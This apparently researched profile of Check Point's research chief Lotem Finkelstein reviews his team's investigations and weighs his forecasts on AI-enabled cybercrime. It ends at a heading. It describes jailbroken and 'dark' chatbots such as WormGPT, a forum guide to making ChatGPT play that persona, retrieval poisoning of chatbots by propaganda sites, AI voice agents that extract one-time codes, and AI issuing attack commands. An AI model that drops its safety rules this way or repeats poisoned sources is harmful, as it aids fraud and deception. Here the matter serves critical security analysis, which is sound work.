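# Lotem Finkelstein: career at Check Point Research and public statements on AI-enabled cybercrime

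## Who is Lotem Finkelstein, and which posts has Finkelstein held?

Lotem Finkelstein is an Israeli threat intelligence specialist and Vice President of Research at the security company Check Point Software Technologies. He joined the company in 2015, while still an engineering student, and rose through its research side over the following decade. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) lists him as vice president on 12 November 2026 and credits him with writing a Check Point Research report on attacks against Israeli organisations.

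Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about who carries out cyber attacks, how and against whom. Cyberint, a threat intelligence firm that Check Point owns, gathers evidence from open sources, technical indicators (traces such as the address of a server that attackers used) and the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software and where criminals run forums and markets. An analyst might start with a suspicious file, work out what it does on a victim's computer and which server it contacts, and then look for older files that contact the same server. The analyst may then be able to identify the group responsible, its motive and other victims.

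Check Point makes its money from security products. Halperin (2026), in *צ'ק פוינט חוזרת למקורות* ("Check Point returns to its roots"), dates the company's founding to 1993 and its first product, a firewall, to 1994. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world. The company's shares trade on Nasdaq, though Globes' *Check Point recovery gains momentum* (2026) describes it as an Israeli cybersecurity company.

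Check Point Research, which Check Point (2021) called its "Threat Intelligence arm", investigates cyber threats and publishes its findings. Going by its *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), it studies real attacks, software flaws, attackers' infrastructure and new techniques. It serves Check Point's customers and the wider intelligence community, according to Cyber Talk's *Executive Thought Leadership*. Some of its research draws on telemetry, the data that Check Point's products send back from customers' networks, which outsiders generally cannot inspect. Its parent company also sells protection from the attacks it warns about, which matters when reading those warnings.

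### Military service and education

Most public information about Finkelstein's earlier career comes from a handful of profiles, few of them dated and none longer than a paragraph. In August 2026, Check Point's *Leadership* page had biographies of sixteen executives, but not Finkelstein.

According to *Lotem Finkelstein* on The Org, a website that publishes companies' organisation charts, he was an intelligence officer in the Israel Defence Forces from 2005 to 2012. He then studied communication systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev from 2012 to 2016, and was a teaching assistant there for a course on wireless networks in 2016.

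His rank is less certain. Finkelstein's speaker biography for *Domestic Kitten*, a conference talk with Kayal, describes his former role as "a Major Officer in the Intelligence Forces of Israel". This most likely means he was a major, but it could mean only that he was a senior officer. The other profiles don't give his rank.

The profiles don't name his unit either, and none gives evidence that he served in Unit 8200, Israel's best-known signals intelligence unit. Three of the executives on Check Point's leadership page did serve there, including the chief executive, Nadav Zafrir.

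### Entry to Check Point and the first posts

According to his speaker biography, Finkelstein joined Check Point's Threat Intelligence and Research organisation "four years ago", which gives a year only if the biography's date is known. InfoconDB, a database of conference talks, has an undated copy in its entry *Lotem Finkelstein*, and someone reading it in 2026 could reasonably conclude that he joined in 2022.

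The original belongs to VB2019, the 2019 conference of Virus Bulletin, a long-running publication on malicious software. Finkelstein gave two talks there. On 2 October he and Aseel Kayal, a malware analyst at Check Point, presented their work on an Iranian surveillance campaign. Grooten (2019), in *VB2019 paper*, confirms the speakers and that the conference was in London. Two days later Finkelstein and Awaskar, in *Asterisk*, described an attack on telephone exchange software. The same biography accompanies both talks. Four years before October 2019 is 2015, which agrees with The Org's starting date of March 2015. He therefore joined about a year before finishing his degree, and must have held the 2016 teaching post alongside the job.

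He worked first as a malware analyst. AAVAR's *Gil Mansharov*, a profile of another Check Point analyst, gives an idea of the work. Mansharov's job was to find and analyse new threats in circulation, partly to improve what Check Point's products can catch and partly to share the results with other researchers. Mansharov belonged to the Threat Intelligence Analysis team, which Finkelstein went on to lead. Amitai Ben Shushan Ehrlich has led it more recently, and SANS's *Amitai Ben Shushan Ehrlich* gives his main focus as attackers who work for states. It is unclear whether the team had the same focus under Finkelstein.

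If Finkelstein's speaker biography is exact, he was leading a team within two years of joining. It places his work as both analyst and team leader in his student years, which ended in 2016. His seven years as an intelligence officer presumably helped him advance quickly.

### Head of the threat intelligence department

According to the same biography, Finkelstein "took over the threat intelligence department" during 2018. His new job was to direct the search for attacks and large-scale operations.

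The Org lists "Threat Intelligence Group Manager" among Finkelstein's posts instead of head of department, but these are probably two names for one job. Oded Awaskar, Finkelstein's fellow speaker in the second London talk, led a team in what Awaskar's biography calls the "Intelligence Group", so Check Point was already using "group" for this kind of unit in 2019.

SecurityInformed, a trade news site, also lists the title of group manager on its page *Lotem Finkelsteen*, which spells the surname differently. This is the same person, with the same employer, former teaching post at Ben-Gurion University and past as a military intelligence officer. The page is undated, but it links to news items including Check Point's exposure of a six-year Iranian surveillance operation (the Rampant Kitten investigation of 2020) and a wave of attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, which followed Microsoft's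 disclosure of flaws in them in March 2021. Finkelstein was therefore probably still group manager in 2020, and perhaps into 2021, although such sites are often slow to update job titles.

Finkelstein's name also appears as "Finkelsteen", so anyone searching for his earlier statements needs both spellings. IT Brief Asia's *Lotem Finkelsteen stories* collects articles on telephone scams against remote workers and on espionage, while SecurityBrief's *Lotem Finkelstein stories* has articles from December 2021 and January 2022. Virus Bulletin's programme already used "Finkelstein" in 2019, so that spelling is not a later correction. The two forms look like different renderings of one Hebrew name. The two story pages are useful for finding articles but are poor evidence about Finkelstein himself, since IT Brief Asia's summary refers to him as "her" and SecurityBrief's as "his". The conference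 biography, which speakers normally supply themselves, uses "his".

### Director, then vice president

The Org's entry lists Finkelstein as Director, Threat Intelligence & Research "since March 2015", which cannot be right. He would have been a director on the day he joined as a student, with no time for the three lower posts listed in the same entry. The date also conflicts with the speaker biography, in which he took over the department only in 2018. March 2015 looks like the date he joined the company. Most likely, a person or program merged several posts at Check Point into one line, keeping the first start date and the last title. The entry also places the teaching post "prior to" the Check Point job, although its own dates put the teaching a year later. The individual dates therefore seem sound, but the sentences that connect them need checking.

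None of the profiles give the date of Finkelstein's promotion to director. He had a director's title by the time he discussed Check Point's annual report on 2022 in *The year of wanton wiper malware and the weaponization of legitimate tools*, on an African technology news site. A review of 2022 would normally come out early in 2023. Since he was a group manager in about 2020, this suggests he was promoted between 2020 and early 2023, though both dates are inferred from undated pages.

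The dates for Finkelstein's later titles are firmer. In April 2025 he signed the introduction to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), the first edition of a yearly report on AI and cyber security, as "Director of Check Point Research". This may have been a new post or a new name for the old one. He was a vice president by 27 January 2026, when a press release quoted him as "VP of Research" (Check Point, 2026). He signed the second edition, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, as "Vice President, Check Point Research".

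Finkelstein was therefore promoted to vice president between April 2025 and late January 2026. The two versions of the title almost certainly describe one post, because IntelFusions used "VP of Research" again in November 2026, four months after the longer form appeared. Some profiles, such as The Org's, still give the outdated title "director of threat intelligence".

| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
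| 2005–2012 | Military intelligence officer, probably a major | The Org for the dates; Kayal and Finkelstein for the rank |
| 2012–2016 | Student of communication systems engineering, Ben-Gurion University | The Org |
| March 2015 | Joins Check Point; first known post is malware analyst | The Org for the month; Kayal and Finkelstein for the year |
| By 2016 | Leader of the Threat Intelligence Analysis team | Kayal and Finkelstein for the period; The Org for the team's name |
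| 2016 | Teaching assistant, alongside the job at Check Point | The Org |
| 2018 | Head of the threat intelligence department, probably the same post as threat intelligence group manager | Kayal and Finkelstein; SecurityInformed for the second title |
| By about early 2023 | Director (start date unknown) | Finkelstein, article on 2022 |
| April 2025 | Director of Check Point Research | Check Point Research, signed introduction |
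| By 27 January 2026 | VP of Research | Check Point, press release |
| July 2026 | Vice President, Check Point Research | Check Point Research, signed introduction |

### Maya Horowitz, the predecessor

Maya Horowitz held very similar titles before Finkelstein did. Her undated speaker profile for RSA Conference, a large security industry event, lists her as Director, Threat Intelligence & Research at Check Point. By then she had spent four years leading the company's hunt for malware, exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the people who use them. Like Finkelstein, she came from military intelligence, where she was an officer for ten years, though her master's degree from Tel Aviv University is in psychology and biology.

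Horowitz had moved up to "VP Research" by mid-2022, when her name and that title appeared above the executive summary of Check Point's mid-year report, *Cyber Attack Trends* (2022).

Horowitz's director title matches the name of the whole organisation Finkelstein joined in 2015, so he may well have worked under her while he ran one of its departments. Her promotion could also explain his, because if she left the director's post in or before 2022, he could have filled it in time to write as a director about that year. This is a guess from job titles, and no Check Point announcement confirms it.

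The handover of the vice presidency is even harder to date. Horowitz held the title in mid-2022 and Finkelstein held it in January 2026, but there is no dated record of when Horowitz gave it up or whether anyone else held it in between. Check Point's leadership page of August 2026 lists neither of them and does not show which executive Check Point Research reports to.

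## What have the teams led by Finkelstein investigated?

The best-documented investigation from Finkelstein's years as head of threat intelligence examined Rampant Kitten, Check Point's name for a surveillance operation that targeted Iranian dissidents and expatriates for about six years. He also spoke for the company about attacks on Microsoft email servers in March 2021 and the return of the Emotet botnet later that year. He rarely appears as an author, and much of the technical work is credited to other people, so the public record of his work is mostly of what he managed or announced.

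### From first clue to publication

An investigation usually starts with something that looks out of place. In Dark Reading's *Inside the Check Point Research Team's Investigation Process*, which dates from Maya Horowitz's time as director, Oded Vanunu, the company's head of products vulnerability research, said that staff collect millions of log entries an hour from Check Point's sensors and analysts search them for breaks in the usual pattern. Horowitz recalled a case that began with typing errors in a Facebook post. A researcher interested in linguistics noticed them, found similar errors in other posts, and so discovered a criminal in Libya who was spreading malware (malicious software).

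Analysts then take the malware apart and look for related malware that shares its code or servers. Only then can they say much about who is responsible, and the evidence is usually circumstantial. Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), a review of the year's campaigns, attributed a phishing operation against India's aerospace industry to a known group, APT36, "with moderate confidence", based on shared infrastructure, the choice of targets and the attackers' working methods. The analysts also found that several groups in Southeast Asia often attack the same networks for years, leaving traces that are hard to separate.

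Publication is the last step in the teams' investigations. The review's timeline has 21 entries for 2025, but Check Point Research keeps a large part of its findings unpublished and uses them to improve products and connect later incidents. The published reports are therefore the company's own selection from its teams' work.

### Rampant Kitten

Check Point Research's *Rampant Kitten*, published on 18 September 2020, began with a Word document in Persian. The document's title referred to the struggle between the Iranian regime and the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an opposition movement that had moved its members from Camp Ashraf in Iraq to Albania. When a victim opened the document, it fetched a template from a website that imitated that of an association of camp residents' families. The template contained a macro, a small program inside an Office file, which tried to download malware.

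The malware checked whether the computer had Telegram, a messaging app popular in Iran. If so, it unpacked three more programs and copied the Telegram files that the attackers needed to take over the account. *Iranian Hackers Found Way Into Encrypted Apps, Researchers Say* (The New York Times, 2020) explains that they could then log in as the victim on another device and read everything there. They did not have to break Telegram's encryption. The malware also took data from KeePass, a password manager, along with documents, screenshots and whatever the victim had copied to the clipboard. To stay on the machine, it replaced Telegram's updater with a modified version that started the malware again.

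Searching for related files, the analysts found four families of Windows malware, which they called variants.

| Variant | Period of use | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| TelB | June–July 2020 | Mainly Telegram data; also KeePass data and documents |
| TelAndExt | May 2019–February 2020 | Mainly Telegram data |
| Python information stealer | February 2018–January 2020 | Data from Telegram, web browsers and the chat program Paltalk |
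| HookInjEx | December 2014–May 2020 | Browser logins, keystrokes, clipboard contents and sound; Telegram data from 2018 |

The evidence firmly links these variants in two pairs. TelB and TelAndExt share a great deal of code, and both contain a leftover file path from a folder called "Aslan". The Python program downloaded a second program that matched HookInjEx completely, and those two variants also used some of the same servers. The link between the pairs is harder to check because Check Point's lists show no server common to both. It seems to depend on historical records of which servers each domain used. The published report shows those connections in a diagram without explaining each step. The operation's six-year age is based on HookInjEx alone.

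The same domain records led to an Android app disguised as a service to help Persian speakers in Sweden get a driving licence. It targeted two-factor codes, the one-time numbers sent as a second proof of identity. The app forwarded any text message beginning with "G-", the prefix of Google's codes, to a phone number supplied by the attackers' server. It did the same with messages from Telegram and other social networks. It could also open Google's real login page and copy the password as the victim typed it. The password and code together would be enough to get into the account. On command, the app recorded the phone's surroundings, for 30 seconds by default, while showing a fake notification that "Google protect" was on.

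Check Point Research gave no number of victims. For Domestic Kitten, the Iranian campaign that Kayal and Finkelstein had presented in London in 2019, it later reported over 1,200 targets and more than 600 successful infections.

In Computer Weekly's *Rampant Kitten spent six years hacking Iranian dissidents*, Finkelstein commented mainly on Rampant Kitten's "striking focus on instant messaging surveillance". He said Telegram was "undecryptable" but "clearly hijackable". The malware supports this, since from 2018 all four variants could take Telegram data. The Check Point report names no authors. Finkelstein ran the department and explained the findings to the press, but it is not known whether he did any of the analysis himself.

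### Who was behind it?

Check Point based its case for an Iranian origin on three pieces of evidence. Registration records for some of the domains named people in Iran. One record included an email address whose username also appeared in many posts on Iranian hacking forums. The known targets, including the Mujahedin-e Khalq and the Azerbaijan National Resistance Organization, opposed the Iranian state.

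The registration records are the weakest evidence, because people can enter false details when they register a domain. One domain on Check Point's list had a record giving "Dubai" as the street, "sharjeh" as the city and Ardabil, in Iran, as the province. The forum posts are better evidence, since a long-standing online identity is harder to fake. The choice of targets suggests who would benefit, but it doesn't show whether the attacker was a government agency or a contractor.

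Check Point Research concluded that the attackers "appear to be operating from Iran" and that this "might be" another case of Iranians collecting intelligence on the regime's opponents. It named no agency, company or individual. Finkelstein was somewhat firmer. He told The New York Times that the infrastructure had led Check Point to conclude that "Iranian entities" were running the attacks against dissidents, and that it was "highly possible" the hackers were freelancers working for Iranian intelligence. Computer Weekly went further and called the group "state-backed" without qualification. The Council on Foreign Relations' database entry *Targeting of Iranian expats and dissidents* (2020) lists Iran only as the suspected sponsor, which is closer to the evidence.

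Miaan Group, a human rights organisation that works on digital security, did name a company in its *Iran Cyber Threat Intelligence Report*, published on the same day as Check Point's report. Miaan had followed the malware since February 2018, when someone sent it to an administrator of a Sufi news site. Several of the file fingerprints in Miaan's report match Check Point's. Miaan found more than 100 victims of that early malware, and over 300 people whose details a fake Telegram login page had captured by September 2019.

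Miaan Group blamed Andromedaa, a software firm in the Iranian city of Mashhad. Its main evidence was a password-protected archive that it found both on the attackers' main server and on a phishing site, where it accompanied a promotion for an Andromedaa tool that promised Telegram channels more members. Miaan took this to mean that the tool's developer was distributing the malware. Check Point also found a page promoting the tool, but described the page as an imitation of the tool's real site, in which case the attackers may simply have borrowed the tool's name as bait. In December 2018 an Iranian state agency said publicly that an Andromedaa app stole users' data, which the firm denied. Such an accusation would be unexpected if the state closely directed the firm, but it does not rule out that the firm worked for the state.

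Similar methods would not settle the question either. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, another group, Ferocious Kitten, hijacked Telegram in the same way. Aseel Kayal, who spoke alongside Finkelstein in 2019, had joined the security company Kaspersky by the time it exposed that group. In Kaspersky's *A 6 year cyberespionage campaign uncovered in the Middle East*, Kayal placed Ferocious Kitten, Domestic Kitten and Rampant Kitten in one "wider ecosystem" of Iranian surveillance, without saying they were the same people.

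One of Check Point's unproven suspicions has some outside support. Its analysts found a deleted 2018 blog post that accused a security expert of plagiarism after an interview with the Al Arabiya television channel. The post linked to a supposed file of evidence, which the analysts could not obtain. A spokesman for the Azerbaijan National Resistance Organization later told The New York Times about a similar trick. He said that in late 2018, three days after he gave Al Arabiya an interview on Iranian cyber security, a supposed editor emailed him a link to complaints about the interview, and his computer was infected when he clicked it. Miaan's researcher examined his files and blamed the same hackers.

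### The numbers Finkelstein helped to announce

In March 2021, attackers raced to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft Exchange. Balmas, Finkelsteen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Exploits on Organizations Worldwide Grow Tenfold after Microsoft’s Revelation of Four Zero-days* that attempts had risen from 700 on 11 March to over 7,200 on 15 March. The United States received 17% of the attempts, and government and military bodies 23%. Finkelstein is rarely a named author, but he is one of four here, and his title shows that he was still threat intelligence group manager. Orange Tsai, of the Taiwanese company DEVCORE, had reported two of the flaws in January, and Check Point discovered none of them.

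An earlier Check Point statement, in Global Security Mag's *Exploits on Organizations World-wide Doubling Every Two to Three Hours* (2021), described much faster growth. That pace can't have lasted long, because doubling every three hours would have produced trillions of attempts in four days. A rise from 700 to 7,200 in that time means doubling about every 28 hours.

Check Point counted attempted attacks, so its figure does not show how many succeeded. The count also covers only a later wave of attacks, at organisations that Check Point tracks. Schneier (2021), in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, places the worst damage before that wave. The attackers were already targeting tens of thousands of servers in late February, and when Microsoft released its fix on 2 March, they went after almost every vulnerable server on the internet.

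Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It had included more than 1.5 million machines before an international police operation took it down in January 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) found that on 15 November, computers infected with another botnet, Trickbot, began installing Emotet again. Emotet's activity soon reached at least half its January level.

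Four named researchers did that technical work, and Finkelstein provided the public comment. In Check Point's *Trickbot Rebirths Emotet* (2021), he called Emotet "our best indicator for future ransomware attacks", because its operators had mostly sold access to gangs that lock up victims' data and demand payment. The "140,000 Victims in 149 Countries" in the announcement's title were Trickbot's, though the title could easily be misread as referring to Emotet's. Check Point Research's weekly bulletin *13th December* (2021) described them more carefully, as victims who "might now be converted into Emotet".

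The period is also unclear. In the announcement, it is the ten months from Emotet's takedown, but Ladutska and colleagues count from the earlier operation against Trickbot and start their charts on 1 November 2020. They also compare the 140,000 with the roughly 400 organisations hit by Conti, a ransomware group, and call it 350 times as many. But their total includes individuals, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

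Finkelstein has the weakest connection to the third figure, a 146% rise in attacks on software vendors in 2021. It comes from Check Point Research's *2022 Security Report* (2022), and Maya Horowitz was the spokesperson in Check Point's original press release (2022). *Check Point Research reveals botnets on the rise, software vendors hit hard* (Knowles, 2022) includes Finkelstein five days later, but he discusses Russia's arrest of members of the REvil ransomware gang. He welcomed the arrests but warned that "you cannot arrest code", since a few members who escaped with the tools could start again elsewhere.

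All three figures are Check Point's own. The company attributes the software-vendor figure to ThreatCloud, its store of telemetry, and the Trickbot count probably comes from there too. Check Point's *Cyber Attacks Increased 50% Year over Year* explains that the company's yearly statistics record what its products detected, as a weekly average per organisation. A rise can therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or a different mix of customers. Automated attacks can also inflate the totals. The same page mentions millions of attempts per hour against a single flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. The 146% increase is good evidence that Check Point's products raised many more alarms at software vendors, but weaker evidence of how much the danger grew.

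### The groups within Check Point Research

Check Point doesn't appear to publish an organisation chart for its research arm, and the arm's size is uncertain. Dark Reading put it at 150 to 200 people, Check Point's January 2022 release at over 100, and an undated company description reprinted by Filigran, a threat intelligence software company, at over 200. The figures may differ because they were counted in different ways.

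According to a staff profile, Amitai Ben Shushan Ehrlich's team, which Finkelstein once led, tracks attackers who work for states. According to SANS's *Roey Shua*, Shua leads forensic incident response, which means working out from the traces on a victim's systems how an intruder got in and what they did. Omer Dembinsky, whom Tech and Biz calls Data Research Manager, has spoken publicly about the monthly attack statistics. The profiles of Ben Shushan Ehrlich and Shua are undated, so either may have changed jobs since.

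The Check Point Research website has a category for AI research, with items as recent as 19 November 2026, but the site lists no one as head of that research. Isabel Mill and Oded Vanunu wrote about OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI in December 2025, and Yarden Porat wrote about flaws in a Cloudflare tool for AI agents in August 2026. Vanunu's involvement suggests that AI research overlaps with the older work on software flaws and may not be a separate team. Check Point Research also continues its conventional investigations, and in autumn 2026 it reported on a new data-stealing program and on a Chinese-speaking attacker in Brazil. As vice president, Finkelstein presumably oversees all of this.

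## What did Finkelstein say about AI and impersonation in 2025, and has it held up?

Finkelstein's first known public comments on AI date from 30 April 2025, when Check Point launched its first AI Security Report at the RSA Conference in San Francisco (KBI.Media, *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report*). He predicted that criminals would soon have "digital twins", AI replicas that imitate how a person thinks and behaves as well as their face and voice. Check Point's second report, in July 2026, described no crime of that kind. The first report's findings on voice and video fraud have held up much better. But the report was wrong about the origin of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and it repeated a figure on Russian propaganda without giving the conditions that produced it.

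Finkelstein's colleagues had been writing about the subject for over two years by then. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* appeared on 6 January 2023, about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and looked at whether criminals were already using it. In an earlier post, the researchers had got ChatGPT to produce a whole attack, from a convincing phishing email to a program that gave them remote control of a computer. Finkelstein himself seems to have made no comment on AI in 2023 or 2024, so his record of forecasts on the subject starts with the 2025 launch.

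His signed introduction to the 2025 report argues that AI threats are "no longer theoretical". He wrote that attackers use AI to improve their own attacks and also target the people and organisations that adopt it. Check Point Research had evidence for both. The leader of FunkSec, a ransomware group, had said that AI powered at least 20% of its operations. Other criminals were stealing ChatGPT accounts (one forum post gave away the logins to 400 of them) or using fake download sites for the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to install malware. The report made its boldest claims about impersonation and was fairly cautious about malware written by AI, which it described as still in its early stages.

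### The scale of deepfake automation

A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a person, usually of their face or voice. Check Point Research sorted deepfakes and AI-written text by medium and by how much of the work a human still does.

| Medium | Made in advance | Generated or altered live | Run with no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Scripts or emails | Replies written during an exchange | A chatbot that holds the whole conversation |
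| Audio | Recorded impersonation | Voice changed during a call | An AI caller that talks with the victim |
| Video | Recorded deepfake | Face swapped during a video call | Interactive AI-generated video |

Eight of the nine cells were already in criminal use or on sale. Check Point Research said in 2026 that the ninth, interactive video with no human operating it, had "not yet been seen".

It is unclear how much evidence a cell needed to be marked. The key to the 2025 chart describes the marked cells as available in markets and exploited in real attacks. Under the looser 2026 description, either an actual incident or a tool on sale was enough. The difference matters most for AI callers, because much of the 2025 evidence for them came from advertisements.

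The main example was a telephone system that went on sale in January 2025. Older systems mostly follow a fixed script to get a one-time password out of the victim, usually for a financial account. A seller of the newer kind told Check Point Research that the sellers write "a skeleton of a speech" and the AI guides the victim from there, on any topic and in any language. The system cost about $20,000 to buy outright, with training and support, or about $500 plus $1.50 a minute. If the $500 is a single payment, buying outright is cheaper only after about 217 hours of calls, so the sellers evidently expected high-volume fraud.

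The seller also supplied sample conversations in Russian and Spanish, but the report names no victim of the system. Criminals do exaggerate what their products can do. Check Point's analysts examined Rhadamanthys, a data-stealing program whose makers advertised AI text recognition, and found traditional machine learning of the kind used in scanning software.

The evidence for recorded video is stronger, because it comes from a fraud with known victims. An operation in Tbilisi, Georgia, used deepfakes of public figures, including Ben Fogle and Martin Lewis, to promote cryptocurrency investments. Over 6,000 people in Britain and Canada lost $35 million, or roughly $5,800 each. The Guardian article that Check Point Research cites is about "call centre scammers", so people on the telephone probably did much of the persuading, and the whole loss shouldn't be attributed to deepfakes.

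Victims had also lost money to live impersonation. Fraudsters reportedly used a live imitation of the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask his wealthy contacts for ransom money, and at least one paid. At the engineering firm Arup, fake executives on a video call persuaded an employee to transfer £20 million.

For text, Check Point had evidence from its own email product, which blocked a blackmail campaign of several thousand messages. Each message reworded the warning that time was running out, presumably to get past filters that detect repeated phrases.

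### Did digital twins arrive?

Finkelstein's digital twin forecast went well beyond this scale. In the launch statement, which Security Solutions Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* (2025) prints in full, he said "all signs point toward an imminent shift". He said digital twins, which he described as "AI-driven replicas capable of mimicking human thought and behaviour", were "just around the corner".

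He didn't say what the signs were or give a date. The report's chapter on impersonation never mentions digital twins, and neither does *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), Check Point Research's own summary. The closest thing is the scale's last column, which covers AI that runs without a human. An AI caller can do that and still know nothing about the person whose voice it imitates, while a digital twin, in Finkelstein's sense, would also have to answer as that person would.

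In the digital identity chapter of its 2026 report, Check Point Research found that several techniques had gone from available to "prevalent" within a year. Voice fraud had changed the most. A service called ATHR now supplied AI voice agents that talked customers of Google, Microsoft and Coinbase through a fake account recovery and asked for their one-time passcode. One operator could run several of these calls at once. ATHR is good evidence for the 2025 report's claim about AI callers because outside researchers documented it, while the claim had previously depended on one seller's account.

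Video fraud still needed people. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia were hiring staff they called "AI models" to appear on romance and investment video calls while software swapped their faces. A North Korean-linked group, UNC1069, reportedly used deepfake video calls and hijacked Telegram accounts to get login details from cryptocurrency targets.

Criminals who did automate behaviour mostly invented people. In an investment fraud that Check Point Research called the "Truman Show" scam, victims joined WhatsApp or Telegram groups of about 90 members, almost all of them AI-generated. Some posed as financial experts and others as fellow investors celebrating their profits. The accompanying phone apps had no trading function, and every balance they showed was a fake generated on a remote server. Other researchers tracked more than 23,000 web domains that led victims to chat groups where AI chatbots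 posed as financial advisers. North Korea used invented identities and CVs to get its own workers hired by Western companies. These schemes imitate human conversation for long periods, which is part of what Finkelstein predicted, but none of them reproduces the mind of a particular person.

Independent sources broadly match Finkelstein's account. In *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, an article for the United Nations crime research institute, Janus (2026) describes a fake video meeting with the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, which staff saw through, and a French woman who paid scammers posing as a famous actor. Both cases involved a copied face or voice, or the use of someone else's identity.

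TrendAI Research's *Unconventional Attack Surfaces* directly addresses replicas of how employees think, communicate and make decisions. TrendAI competes with Check Point and has a similar interest in selling protection, yet the paper reports no publicly documented compromise of such a replica. The nearest precedent it gives is the North Korean job fraud, which used invented people.

The technology for digital twins has advanced. TrendAI Research lists companies that already offer replicas of employees, including Viven.ai, whose product draws on a worker's messages and documents to answer when the worker is away. Copying someone's knowledge and writing style is now fairly routine, but copying their judgement is only beginning. TrendAI worries mainly that attackers will hijack replicas built by employers, though it also expects criminals to make their own from leaked data. In an accompanying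 infographic, apparently from March 2026, Trend Micro (2026) forecast that attackers would start targeting employee replicas within 12 to 18 months. So almost a year after Finkelstein called digital twins imminent, a rival company still expected the first attacks to be at least a year away.

On the available evidence, Finkelstein's forecast was premature. He said the shift was imminent, but more than a year later his team's report had no example of it. The lack of cases isn't conclusive, because a victim who received messages from a good replica might never learn that AI wrote them, and investigators would struggle to tell those messages from ones written by a criminal who had read the person's old emails.

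His more modest point, that a familiar face or voice no longer proves who someone is, looks sound. Check Point Research cites a controlled study in which ordinary viewers flagged only about 30% of AI-generated faces as fake. Trained "super-recognizers", people who are unusually good at recognizing faces, caught 41%. The 2026 report recommends confirming a person's identity through a separate, trusted channel.

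### WormGPT and the market for criminal models

The launch announcement also warned about "custom-built Dark LLMs" such as FraudGPT and WormGPT. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and computer code, and a "dark" one is sold to criminals without the usual safety rules. The 2025 report covered these products over several pages and described a "new wave" of them, including GhostGPT and HackerGPT, but it also said that ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface were the models criminals used most.

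A year later, Check Point Research described the rise and fall of the special models. Users on criminal forums had found them technically weak, and most of the remaining customers had little skill. Serious attackers mainly used ordinary commercial models, either by getting around the safety rules or by using stolen accounts. Some wanted to run open-source models on their own machines, but those who tried reported more mistakes and high hardware costs.

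There were signs of this weakness from the start. Rafael Morais, the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who created WormGPT, told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid for it, with licences costing between €500 and €5,000. He said that anyone testing it would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI", although he thought its large data set gave it an edge. The service had also begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. The 2025 report's remark about ChatGPT's popularity therefore reflected what criminals were doing more accurately than its pages on dark models.

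Check Point Research was wrong to say that someone had created WormGPT "by jailbreaking ChatGPT", that is, by using prompts that make the model ignore its safety rules. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a copy of the original analysis by the email security firm SlashNext, identifies the underlying model as GPT-J, which dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Morais also told Krebs on Security that the service had used GPT-J since launch. Both accounts may come from the developer, but there is no competing evidence that the original model was ChatGPT.

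The mistake probably arose because the name "WormGPT" was being used for several things by 2025. The 2025 report reproduces a forum post called "Convert ChatGPT to WormGPT", which gives instructions for making ChatGPT play a character of that name. The name had also become a label for a whole class of tools. According to CyberScoop, sellers usually assemble these from open-source models, and a researcher at Cato Networks traced two later variants to xAI's Grok and Mistral AI's Mixtral. A jailbroken chatbot could have carried the name in 2025, but the "notorious" original was not a jailbroken chatbot.

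The 2026 report also overstates what is known about WormGPT's end. It says that a breach exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 paying customers. Zimmermann notes in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the operators had not confirmed the breach. The sample looked like real user records and included email addresses and some payment method information. The breach may well have happened, but the number is too uncertain to show how large the market was.

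### The Pravda figure

The most quotable number in the 2025 report is that leading chatbots repeated false stories from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of propaganda websites, about 33% of the time. Check Point Research attributed it to "a recent study" and linked to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) came out on 6 March, eight weeks before Check Point launched its report.

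NewsGuard picked 15 false stories that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a request from someone with bad intentions. The percentages in the AI Incident Database imply that 151 of the 450 responses repeated the falsehood, 217 debunked it and 82 gave no answer. The 33% is therefore a failure rate for questions about known falsehoods, and many of those questions were worded to draw out a bad answer. Check Point left out those conditions, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the rate in everyday use.

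A later peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found far less repetition. Researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots on 22 April 2025, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of 416 responses (5%) supported the disinformation, and 8% cited Pravda sites. Almost all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the main problem was a shortage of good information on obscure topics, and found little sign that Russia had successfully manipulated the models. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

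The second study is small, and only five of its prompts came from NewsGuard, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong. In that study, 13.5% of the responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, still supported the false claims. But ISD, an organisation that researches extremism and disinformation, also found that popular models rarely cite Pravda links. Check Point could not have known the later results in April 2025, though it could have described NewsGuard's method.

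The report's press release, as published by Security Solutions Media, wrongly presents the Pravda case as an example of how attackers "manipulate AI training data". The full report correctly calls it "retrieval poisoning", in which propagandists put false material online for chatbots to find when they search the web.

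## What does Finkelstein say about AI carrying out attacks, and how strong is the evidence?

During 2026 Finkelstein went from saying that AI changes how attacks work to saying that it carries them out. His best evidence is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which AI issued most of the commands, although the person in charge still typed more than a thousand instructions. His other two main cases are mostly about criminals using AI to write software. Nobody knows how common AI-run attacks are, because investigators usually learn of AI's role only when an attacker makes a mistake or an AI company notices.

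### Three statements in 2026

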